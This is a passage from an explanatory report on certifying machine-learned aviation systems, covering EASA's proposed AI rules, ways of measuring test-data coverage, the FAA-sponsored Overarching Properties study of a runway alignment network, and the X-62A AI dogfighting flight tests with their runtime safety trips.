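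Once the standard is published, the authorities will still have to accept it as a means of compliance. EASA wants it to keep covering both aircraft and ground systems, to follow a model from requirements to installation, and to reflect experience from many kinds of project. EASA also worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities formally endorse the standard, as they did DO-178C, and run joint pilot projects. Until the standard is endorsed, the paper advises companies to build modular machine-learned components, so that each can satisfy whichever authority's requirements are stricter.

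## The European Union's proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation

EASA is writing European rules on AI in aviation and wants ED-324/ARP6983 because the standard would probably become an accepted means of complying with them. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, requires the European Commission to bring AI into aviation law. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and, as of September 2026, had not yet replied to the public comments.

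### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI safety components of products that EU law already regulates. Under Chapter III, Section 2, providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, give users clear information, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

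The AI Act's Section 2 requirements apply directly to products such as lifts and toys. Most of the Act does not apply to aircraft, which are listed separately in Section B of Annex I. Instead, Article 108 amended Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation, so that the Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components under that law. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore deal with aviation rules and their usual authority. Because the Commission need not copy the requirements exactly, EASA can fit them to existing aviation methods, such as hazard assessment. The Act's regulatory sandboxes will cover aircraft only once aviation law includes the requirements.

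In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, largely because the supporting standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a year later than first planned. The 2028 date matters less for aircraft than for products such as lifts, because the requirements can bind aircraft manufacturers only through aviation rules that the Commission has yet to adopt.

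The same regulation extended Article 108, adding a paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation law that concern crews, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, reproduces the paragraph. EASA had drafted its first proposal for the narrower original list of articles and had treated other parts of aviation as a later possibility.

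The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which affects cockpit aids. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers health and safety. According to the regulation's preamble, a system intended solely to assist users has no safety purpose. An aid that only advises pilots would therefore count only if a wrong answer could endanger the flight. That depends on whether the pilots would notice the error, which Boeing misjudged for MCAS.

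### Levels of AI

EASA's proposal grew out of its *AI Roadmap 2.0*, published in May 2023, and a series of concept papers. The roadmap sorts systems by how the human and the machine divide the work. EASA (2026) summarised the levels for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting maintenance records |
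| 1 | AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Outlining the runway on a pilot's display |
| 2 | AI decides or acts automatically, under human oversight | Steering the aircraft to the gate while the pilots watch |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone that nobody is watching |

These levels are separate from development assurance levels, which depend on how severe a failure would be. A drone surveying empty sea could be at Level 3 and still need little assurance, while a Level 1 display would need much more if it might mislead a crew into a crash. EASA adjusts its demands according to both. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 raises questions about how the crew and the machine share authority, and a more severe failure condition requires more assurance work.

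EASA applies the same principle to AI tools that engineers and airlines use on the ground. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It covers data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2 and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* points out that EASA chose technology-neutral requirements instead of adapting each existing regulation. A second proposal is meant to connect these requirements to the existing regulations.

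### A cockpit decision aid under the framework

In its 2024 concept paper (Issue 2), EASA divides an applicant's work into four building blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. The invented example below shows what an applicant would do in each block for a cockpit decision aid. A real aid of this kind, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, was among ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. The competition was a showcase and did not grant approval. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI as helping crews to organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty.

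Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill in flight, and an AI aid ranks three airports by flying time, weather, runway and medical care. In the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes the aid's task, users and limits. The aid is at Level 1 because the crew choose the airport. It would be at Level 2 if it also automatically entered the new route into the flight computer under the crew's oversight.

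The analysis also includes a hazard assessment. A blank screen would be a nuisance, but a plausible ranking based on an old weather report would be worse, because with a blank screen the crew could still choose an airport in the usual way. The applicant must also consider whether an attacker could feed the aid false data, and complete an ethics assessment covering issues including privacy, accountability and the risk that pilots lose skills they no longer practise.

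AI assurance covers the data and the model, mainly through learning assurance. The operational design domain might specify the regions, aircraft types and weather data sources for which the aid is suitable. Developers also need to be able to explain the aid's behaviour, and investigators need records to reconstruct what it showed the crew.

Under human factors, the applicant works out what explanation a busy crew can use. Kairós emphasises that pilots can trace its system's reasoning, which should help them spot a wrong assumption. But a neat explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities check whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The applicant could test this by giving ordinary crews a mix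 of good and bad rankings during simulated emergencies.

Risk mitigation deals with the uncertainty that remains. For example, a conventional program could remove every airport that is closed, out of fuel range or without a long enough runway before the AI ranks the rest. This would rule out the most dangerous suggestions, but it would not ensure that the AI ranks the remaining airports well.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only machine learning and deep learning. The agency's roadmap places large language models in a separate category, hybrid AI, which it leaves for later. A company that now wanted to offer an aid built on a large language model would have to negotiate much of the evidence case by case.

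### Covering the whole operational design domain

One of the hardest objectives EASA sets is to show that the test data cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". The data are complete if no relevant combination of conditions is missing, and representative if the conditions occur in them about as often as developers expect in service.

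Engineers usually approach completeness with a grid like Daedalean's, in which each cell is one combination of parameter intervals. The test data should reach every cell. With ten intervals per parameter, five parameters make 100,000 cells and ten make ten billion. A simulator that tested one cell per second would take about 317 years to test ten billion.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to reduce the number. The team, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tried it on VerticalCAS, a simplified research version of ACAS X that gives climb and descent advice. Five quantities define an encounter:

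| Quantity | Range | Intervals | After simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height difference | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **Total cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

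Most of the reduction came from treating two quantities as fixed. The intruder flew level in all the scenarios, so its vertical speed needed only one interval. The team also ignored the previous advisory because it does not describe the positions or motion of the aircraft.

They then removed cells that they considered impossible or harmless. An aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute can change height by about 53 feet per second. If the two aircraft count as dangerously close within 100 feet, the greatest height difference that can still end in a near-collision is

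h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

where τ is the time to closest approach in seconds and the heights are in feet. Ten seconds before closest approach, the limit is 633 feet, so the team dropped every cell with a larger difference. After about 26 seconds the limit reaches 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. The team also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. These two rules left 76,416 cells.

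The team's 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations reached only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. Before the team applied the two rules, the data reached 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36%, so the rules removed more than two-thirds of the cells that the data had reached. The low coverage is unsurprising because the team had not designed the simulations for coverage. The list of empty cells is more useful, since engineers can turn them into new test scenarios.

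Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. The height limit supports this claim well for a level intruder, since it follows from what the aircraft can physically do. The other reductions are harder to defend. Covering all 76,416 cells would still leave climbing and descending intruders untested. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory helps determine which of 45 networks gives the advice. If a vertical system worked the same way, one test could mark a cell as covered even though most of the system's networks had never run there.

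Removing encounters in which the aircraft are separating is the most doubtful step. Bad advice can make these aircraft converge again, as in one of the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found, and a test set without these encounters could miss such a fault.

A cell also counts as covered once it contains a single data point, even if that point does not show that the advice was right. The measure resembles statement coverage in DO-178C in this respect. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient. They call the study a proof of concept and have not yet tried the method on a domain with many parameters. The method also does not handle categories with no natural order, such as types of runway marking.

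### Matching the data to real operations

EASA suggests standard statistical tests for representativeness, including the chi-squared test, which compares the number of data points in each interval with the number expected. A follow-up study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), found the chi-squared test unsuitable for large data sets. With enough data, the test rejects differences too small to matter. For example, if the intruder should be above the aircraft in exactly half of all encounters but is above it in 50.1% of the data, a set of 2,000 encounters scores 0.008 and passes, because the usual limit is 3.84. A set of two million with the same proportions scores 8 and fails.

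The team instead used measures of how large the mismatch is, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the expected share of the data in each interval, and Q(x) is the actual share. The result is zero when the two match perfectly and grows as they differ more. In the example, it is about 0.000002 for both data sets.

EASA sets no numerical limit, so the team proposed its own. It rates a divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or above as a failure. These limits look generous in a simple case. If the intruder is above the aircraft in 75% of the data instead of the expected 50%, the divergence is 0.144 (using natural logarithms), which still counts as good. The team does require a written rationale at that level, but an authority might reasonably want a stricter limit. The method also checks one parameter at a time, so it could miss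 a pattern such as all the fast intruders in the data approaching from above.

Completeness also conflicts with representativeness, because filling every cell adds more rare encounters than representative data would contain. Developers could keep two test sets, one with realistic proportions for estimating error rates and one spread across all the cells for finding gaps.

### When no pilot is watching

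On 3 June 2026 EASA published the proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this is the last concept paper planned under the roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, whose users may be far from the operation or not present.

Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and facts that people can read. EASA noted in 2024 that aviation's high safety standards were leading some applicants to return to such methods. Symbolic methods should fit the existing software rules better than neural networks do, because a reviewer can trace a written rule to a requirement.

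Level 3 is a larger step because it can remove the crew, who could reject a bad ranking in the decision-aid example. Designers must then replace that protection with monitors, backups or limits on where the aircraft may fly. A remote supervisor gives limited protection if a fault leaves only seconds to respond. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, reporting on EASA's first roadmap, distinguished more autonomous systems (3A) from fully autonomous ones (3B). EASA suggests that authorities establish who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

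### Where the rules stand

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on NPA 2025-07, which Ryan reports closed in March 2026. In September, EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. The second proposal will apply the general framework to each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not been published by September. It will be a large task because EASA's terms of reference cover the regulations on crews, air traffic management, aerodromes, drone traffic and information security, and all related certification specifications.

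Applicants can seek approval before the rules are final. EASA already uses the concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design with features that existing rules do not cover. However, applicants have to work from guidance that EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed.

EASA's replies are still pending, and the clearest objections so far come from engineers who have tried to apply that guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them. Stefani and colleagues make the same complaint about coverage, noting that EASA and Collins Aerospace, in a 2023 joint project, judged the completeness of the data by looking at a plot.

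EASA can reasonably answer that methods are still changing, that industry standards such as ED-324 are the better place to specify them, and that DO-178C also sets objectives and leaves developers to choose their tools. But DO-178C defines structural coverage precisely enough for a developer and an authority to agree when the work is finished. EASA's requirement for full coverage is not yet that precise, because the result depends on how the applicant divides the domain and which cells it leaves out.

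EASA's conference paper proposes that authorities develop common terms, questions and expectations about evidence. This partly addresses manufacturers' fear of having to certify everything twice, for EASA and the FAA. However, the paper does not propose a single set of rules, so the two authorities could still use the same terms but accept different evidence.

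## A runway alignment network at the highest assurance level: the FAA's Overarching Properties study

EASA is writing new rules for AI in aircraft, whereas the FAA expects to rely mostly on its existing ones. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA reasons that its regulations already require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function and the designer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The agency used these rules when software first entered aircraft and expects them to be adequate for learned AI too, but it still needs a means of compliance for such systems.

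The Overarching Properties are a candidate approach to certification in which a product must have three general properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) before the authority approves it. The FAA sponsored researchers at GE to apply them to neural networks. The team's latest report, from July 2026, concerns a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. They assume it needs Level A, two levels above the cap in the draft industry standard. According to *DEM* (2024), a paper on certifying the outputs of neural networks, earlier work had discussed Levels D and C but none had reached Level A.

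### The roadmap and its follow-up

The FAA's seven principles are to work within the existing aviation system, concentrate on safety, avoid describing AI as a person, treat learned and learning AI separately, proceed in small steps, begin where the risk is low, and use industry standards. The FAA avoids describing AI as a person because it thinks such language obscures the fact that responsibility moves to the system's designer when automation takes over a pilot's task.

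The low-risk places to start are experimental aircraft, small drones and minor functions. The FAA suggests that Level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause a loss of control. In 2024 the agency thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

The roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents for late 2024, one asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early and the other listing points to discuss with the FAA. It scheduled a paper recording settled policy on particular uses for early 2026, and gave no date for formal advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed nothing on 28 September 2026, but this shows only that no consultation was open that day.

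The clearest result so far is the issue paper for the Collins cruise-level function, which Bezzecchi and colleagues say applies to several types of equipment approval. The agency has also continued to meet with industry, and SAE International and EUROCAE presented their draft standard at one such meeting in August 2025.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in February 2026 would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and setting stable policy on some subjects. In August, Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that the bill had bipartisan support in both houses and was still under consideration.

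### Steering after touchdown

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, imagine an aircraft that must land itself, perhaps because the pilots are incapacitated, and then keep its nose pointing along the centre of the runway while it slows down. The team chose this example from four candidates using a weighted score, which gave suitability for publication the top weight of 9, safety criticality a weight of 1, and the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of 0. These weights are sensible for an exercise in argument, but they did not favour an example with much existing evidence.

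The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, with an input filter and a neural network. The filter is meant to reject images unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to choose a correction and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues consider one version in which a human can override the autopilot (EASA's Level 2) and one with no human (Level 3).

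The study's hazard assessment rates both the loss of steering guidance and wrong guidance as catastrophic. A filter can cause a loss of guidance by rejecting too many images, or wrong guidance by accepting too many. Daedalean's system, by contrast, could safely withhold uncertain estimates because a pilot was flying.

The team used a network already trained in earlier research, along with public flight-simulator images from Stanford University. The images show a single runway from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna Caravan, at one image per second. The original researchers wanted a network simple enough to analyse with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, so they cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted each image to a greyscale picture of 128 by 256 pixels, and divided it into 128 squares. They then averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which left a picture of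 8 by 16 pixels. The network that takes this picture as input has about 2,300 adjustable numbers.

The researchers trained one network for each of four conditions and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. They tested all five on 26,396 other images. The table shows the average loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

| Trained on | Tested on morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
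|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues use the network trained on all conditions. Its loss is four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions, but it still does better at night than the network trained only on night images.

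These losses combine the squared error in distance with the squared error in angle, so they can't be read as errors in metres. If the loss is a simple sum of the two, in metres and degrees, a value of 15.7 could mean a typical error of 4 metres with a perfect angle, or of 4 degrees with a perfect position. A 4-metre error might be tolerable in the middle of a wide runway but dangerous near the edge. The loss is also an average, so it doesn't show how large the worst errors were.

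### Three properties and ten premises

The Overarching Properties came from a group of specialists whom the FAA invited to reduce the existing standards for software, hardware and systems to a few general statements. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, recount that the group also tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, published the properties without criteria:

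- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

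By these definitions, MCAS arguably satisfied correctness but not intent. The Overarching Properties would not necessarily have prevented this, because they take the safety assessment as given, much as DO-178C does.

An applicant shows that a product has the properties by means of an argument, in which a claim rests on premises and each premise needs evidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, wrote ten premises for neural networks:

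| Property | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Intent | A1: The requirements correctly cover the stakeholders' needs.<br>A2: There is a way to verify that the network meets the requirements.<br>A3: The development data contain no malicious examples.<br>A4: The requirements deal properly with inputs outside the expected range. |
| Correctness | B1: The developers trained the network on the intended data.<br>B2: The data for the final check represent the foreseeable operating conditions.<br>B3: The network and its input filter meet their requirements.<br>B4: The finished product correctly handles inputs outside the expected range. |
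| Innocuity | C1: The safety assessment identifies every failure that could have an unacceptable impact.<br>C2: The requirements counter every one of those failures. |

The 2026 version keeps this structure with some changes. Under intent, for example, the development data must also suit the operating conditions and contain no incorrect examples. The team that develops the network and the team that checks it must use separate data. Conventional parts of the aircraft can still follow DO-178C and the other existing standards.

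According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the three properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance on their own. Daw and Holloway reply that they are deliberately abstract so that applicants can use them for technologies with no agreed standard, and list more than a dozen case studies. They acknowledge that an applicant must therefore propose and justify the safety objectives as well as the way to meet them. Experience so far suggests that this work will not shrink quickly. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) applied the properties to three aviation systems and found some common ground, but the strategies differed with the technology and its use.

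The premises are still specific enough to expose gaps in the runway example, although Paul and colleagues do not use them this way. Under A1, the requirements should cover everything the flight management system needs. Those listed for the perception unit cover only the angle, not the distance from the centreline, and set no limit on the error. They also mention the approach, but all the images show an aircraft already on the runway. Paul and colleagues describe the main requirement on the training data as notional and leave its quality out of scope.

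The example would also fail B2. Images of one simulated runway cannot represent runways in general, as Daedalean's results on unfamiliar runways suggest. The 26,396 test images also count as development data under the team's own definitions, so the data for the final check do not exist yet.

### Why innocuity is so hard

Developers of ordinary software can remove any code that doesn't trace to a requirement, or show that it is harmless. They cannot do this with a neural network's parameters, which can't be traced to requirements. The FAA calls innocuity, the property that the unrequired parts of a system are harmless, the largest challenge for AI.

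The GE team looks for failures instead of unexplained parts. If the safety assessment has identified every dangerous behaviour (C1) and the requirements counter all of them (C2), no part of the network, explained or not, can have an unacceptable impact. In their 2023 report, Paul and colleagues called this an "ad-hoc solution".

The logic is valid, but the claim of innocuity depends almost entirely on C1, and so on nobody having overlooked a failure. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify an AI system's abnormal behaviour at all. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove the list of failures complete, and they say their own list for the runway system is not exhaustive.

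A network will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary image. Paul and colleagues count this as a failure condition if it could contribute to an accident, though it is normal for a network and a narrower analysis might leave it out. The perception unit cannot catch the error because it has nothing to compare the answer with.

For Level A, the team therefore changed C2 so that requirements on a downstream component, here the flight management system, can counter failures that the perception unit cannot counter itself. To claim innocuity, the applicant must show that adequate downstream requirements exist. Other engineers then verify separately that the downstream component meets them. This is reasonable, since aircraft designers often protect one component with another, but whether a network has innocuity could then depend on the aircraft it is installed in.

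The team's earlier work on a Level D system shows how hard it can be to demonstrate the other two properties. The system used two networks to monitor a flight recorder's backup battery, and the team had trained one of them on data from a single battery. Daw and Holloway report that the study established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because the data were not representative enough. The result is odd because the 2023 argument for innocuity works only if the network also has correctness.

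### Ten cycles of disagreement

Paul and colleagues give only one downstream requirement for the runway system. The flight management system must announce a failure when the outputs of all three perception units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They present this rule as a simple example and note that there are other methods, but the innocuity argument for this system depends on it. They do not test the rule, and the calculations below are not theirs.

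The aircraft keeps rolling during the ten cycles and covers a distance of 10 × cycle length × speed. Paul and colleagues do not specify the cycle length or the speed. The table assumes 40 metres per second for a light aircraft and 70 for an airliner, with no braking. It also shows how far each would drift sideways if it pointed 3 degrees away from the centreline throughout.

| Cycle length | Time to alarm | Light aircraft: distance | Light aircraft: drift | Airliner: distance | Airliner: drift |
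|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 20 m | 1 m | 35 m | 2 m |
| 0.1 s | 1 s | 40 m | 2 m | 70 m | 4 m |
| 0.2 s | 2 s | 80 m | 4 m | 140 m | 7 m |
| 1 s | 10 s | 400 m | 21 m | 700 m | 37 m |

At ten cycles per second or more, the delay seems tolerable. At one cycle per second, the rate of the training images, an airliner that started in the middle of a 45-metre-wide runway would leave it before the alarm. Braking would shorten these distances. For example, at a steady deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the light aircraft would cover 300 metres in ten seconds instead of 400.

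Requiring the cycles to be consecutive can lengthen the delay. Suppose the three units give unrelated wrong answers, but two of them agree in one cycle out of ten. Each agreement restarts the count, so the average wait is about 19 cycles. The rule also needs a tolerance, because three networks will almost never output the same number. If the tolerance is too small, the alarm will sound on normal landings, and if the tolerance is too large, the alarm will miss real errors.

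The alarm also does not steer the aircraft, though a pilot who hears it might take over. If nobody is supervising, an aircraft that stops using the three outputs loses its steering guidance, which the team rated as catastrophic in its hazard assessment. Paul and colleagues mention that the flight management system could take "appropriate actions" but do not specify any.

### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

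If all three units place the aircraft 5 metres to the left of its real position, they agree, so there is no alarm and the autopilot steers 5 metres too far to the right. The rule also gives no alarm if two units agree on a wrong answer and the third is right. If the flight management system followed the majority, it would discard the right answer.

Such cases would be rare if the units failed independently. If each were wrong in 1% of cycles, all three would be wrong together in one cycle in a million. But if a tenth of each unit's errors came from a cause that affected all three, the units would be wrong together in about one cycle in a thousand.

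Several shared causes are plausible. Paul and colleagues describe only one network, and if all three units used it or close relatives of it, they would share its weakness at night. They would probably also share the image processing, which keeps the brightest pixels, so reflections on a wet runway could outshine the centreline in all three pictures. Cameras in different places should help with a dirty lens or glare from one angle, but not with gaps in the training data.

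The Overarching Properties presuppose a safety assessment that includes evaluating common modes, which are ways that supposedly separate parts can fail together. Paul and colleagues list misleading output from the three units combined as a catastrophic failure condition, but they do not analyse how similar networks might produce it. The disagreement rule cannot detect such output when the units agree.

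A check that used different kinds of sensor would be stronger. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system that keeps an aircraft on a runway or taxiway using three monitors, which rely on inertial sensors, GPS and conventional computer vision. The system slows or stops the aircraft if necessary. Poor light does not affect GPS, so a sufficiently accurate GPS monitor could catch an error that all the cameras shared. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines monitoring for a similar camera-based network on an uncrewed aircraft.

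GE's design allows such a check because the flight management system also receives data from other sensors. The FAA asks why a backup of this kind, if it can guarantee safe performance, is not the main system. One possible answer is that stopping is safe but not very useful, and an aircraft that stops too readily would block the runway.

### Evidence still to collect

Paul and colleagues did not build the complete system, test it in flight, or collect evidence for the premises. The only measurements in their report are the losses on simulated images, which they do not use to support any premise. At one image per second, the test images amount to about seven hours of rolling along a runway. Even if the network had made no dangerous error in that time, the rule of 3/n would support only the claim that such errors happen no more than about once every two and a half hours.

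The team wrote the hazards and requirements in a formal language, so that software can assemble a full safety argument once the evidence exists. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, had already listed for NASA the kinds of evidence a learned component needs, but not how much would be enough at each level of criticality. Paul and colleagues leave several related questions open, including how to test whether data are representative, how to define an abnormal image so that the input filter can reject it, and how to give a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. An applicant would need that probability to include the network in a fault tree.

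## Fighter aircraft flown by learned software: the X-62A and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

In December 2022, machine-learned software controlled the flight path of a US fighter for the first time. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School had modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. By September 2023 it was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A has flown a good deal, whereas GE's runway study offered a careful safety argument with no flight evidence. Nobody has certified the networks that flew the X-62A, but the Air Force could take the risk because a separate, trusted system, a form of runtime assurance, would disconnect them before the aircraft broke a limit. The Air Force has since ordered fighters called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which have no pilot on board to take over.

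### From simulation to flight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 and chose the dogfight as its test problem. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), human pilots must master the same basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

The programme's developers trained agents, programs that read the state of the fight and choose the next control command. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agents for good results in simulated fights. The 2021 paper describes an agent with several policies, each specialised for one part of a fight, and a selector that switches between them. The agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulation, but came second in DARPA's competition of August 2020. The winner,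 from Heron Systems, also beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

An agent trained this way learns only what its designers reward or penalise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the developers had to add structural limits before live flights. This was an ordinary missing requirement, and it was easy to spot because every pilot knows that overloading can break a wing.

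DARPA skipped its planned next phase, flying the agents on small-scale aircraft, and went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Four developers supplied dogfighting agents. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which was testing its own agents for longer-range combat, counted 12 flights by the two programmes between 1 and 16 December 2022. All the opponents were simulated.

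The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Shield AI, which bought Heron, describes one in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so they suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range, and engineers built it into the training.

### Safety trips and the dogfights of 2023

Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the agent with a switch. The aircraft also had an automatic system of "safety trips", which the school had relied on since the late 1990s and left unchanged. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the school rated all of these tests "low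 risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

Because the safety trips did not depend on the agents, engineers could change the agents freely. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, told Defense One (2024) that they loaded new software while the aircraft waited to take off and switched between versions in the air. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. Under DO-178C, each change would have required developers to renew part of the certification evidence. The flights therefore provide reasonable evidence about the safety trips, which stayed the same, but very little about any one version of an agent.

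In September 2023 the X-62A flew against the crewed F-16, first in defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, then nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The FAA guidance that Boeing relied on for the 737 MAX gives a test pilot three seconds to respond to a malfunction. The main protection against a collision at that moment must therefore have been the planned separation and the automatic limits, rather than the safety pilot.

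The safety pilots did not use their switch in the dogfights. A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said there were no violations of the training rules, which set safety and ethical norms for mock combat. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports the Defense Department's statement that the team had trained and tested agents on these rules, including the one on keeping a clear avenue of fire. Officials have kept the winner secret.

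This is a good record, but none of these accounts gives the number of safety trips, the figure most relevant to certification. A safety trip acts before a pilot has to, so an agent could have set off many trips without a pilot touching the switch. In the same video, Valpiani acknowledged that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

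Kohler also calls the flights the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. That is true only if "autonomy" means choosing where the aircraft goes. In the 2000s NASA put neural networks into the flight controls of a modified F-15 to help it handle normally after damage. The pilot still chose the path, while the networks kept learning in flight and adjusted the commands to the control surfaces. Engineers imitated damage by freezing one half of the horizontal tail. With the networks on, the aircraft's response in pitch generally improved, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. A network that adapts to the aircraft can interfere with the control of a pilot who is adapting at the same time, and a test of the network alone would miss this.

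### What the X-62A has flown since

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024 (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). Shield AI told DefenseScoop (2024) that the agent on that flight was a direct descendant of the one that won for Heron in 2020.

A project called Have Remy tested AI agents at evading missiles in 2025. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations whose physics varied at random. The idea is that an agent that can fly many slightly inaccurate simulations of an aircraft can also fly the real one. The best agents moved up to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew against simulated missiles on half a dozen live flights. The crew took off by hand, picked an agent on a tablet and let it fly until it had dodged the missile,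 been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

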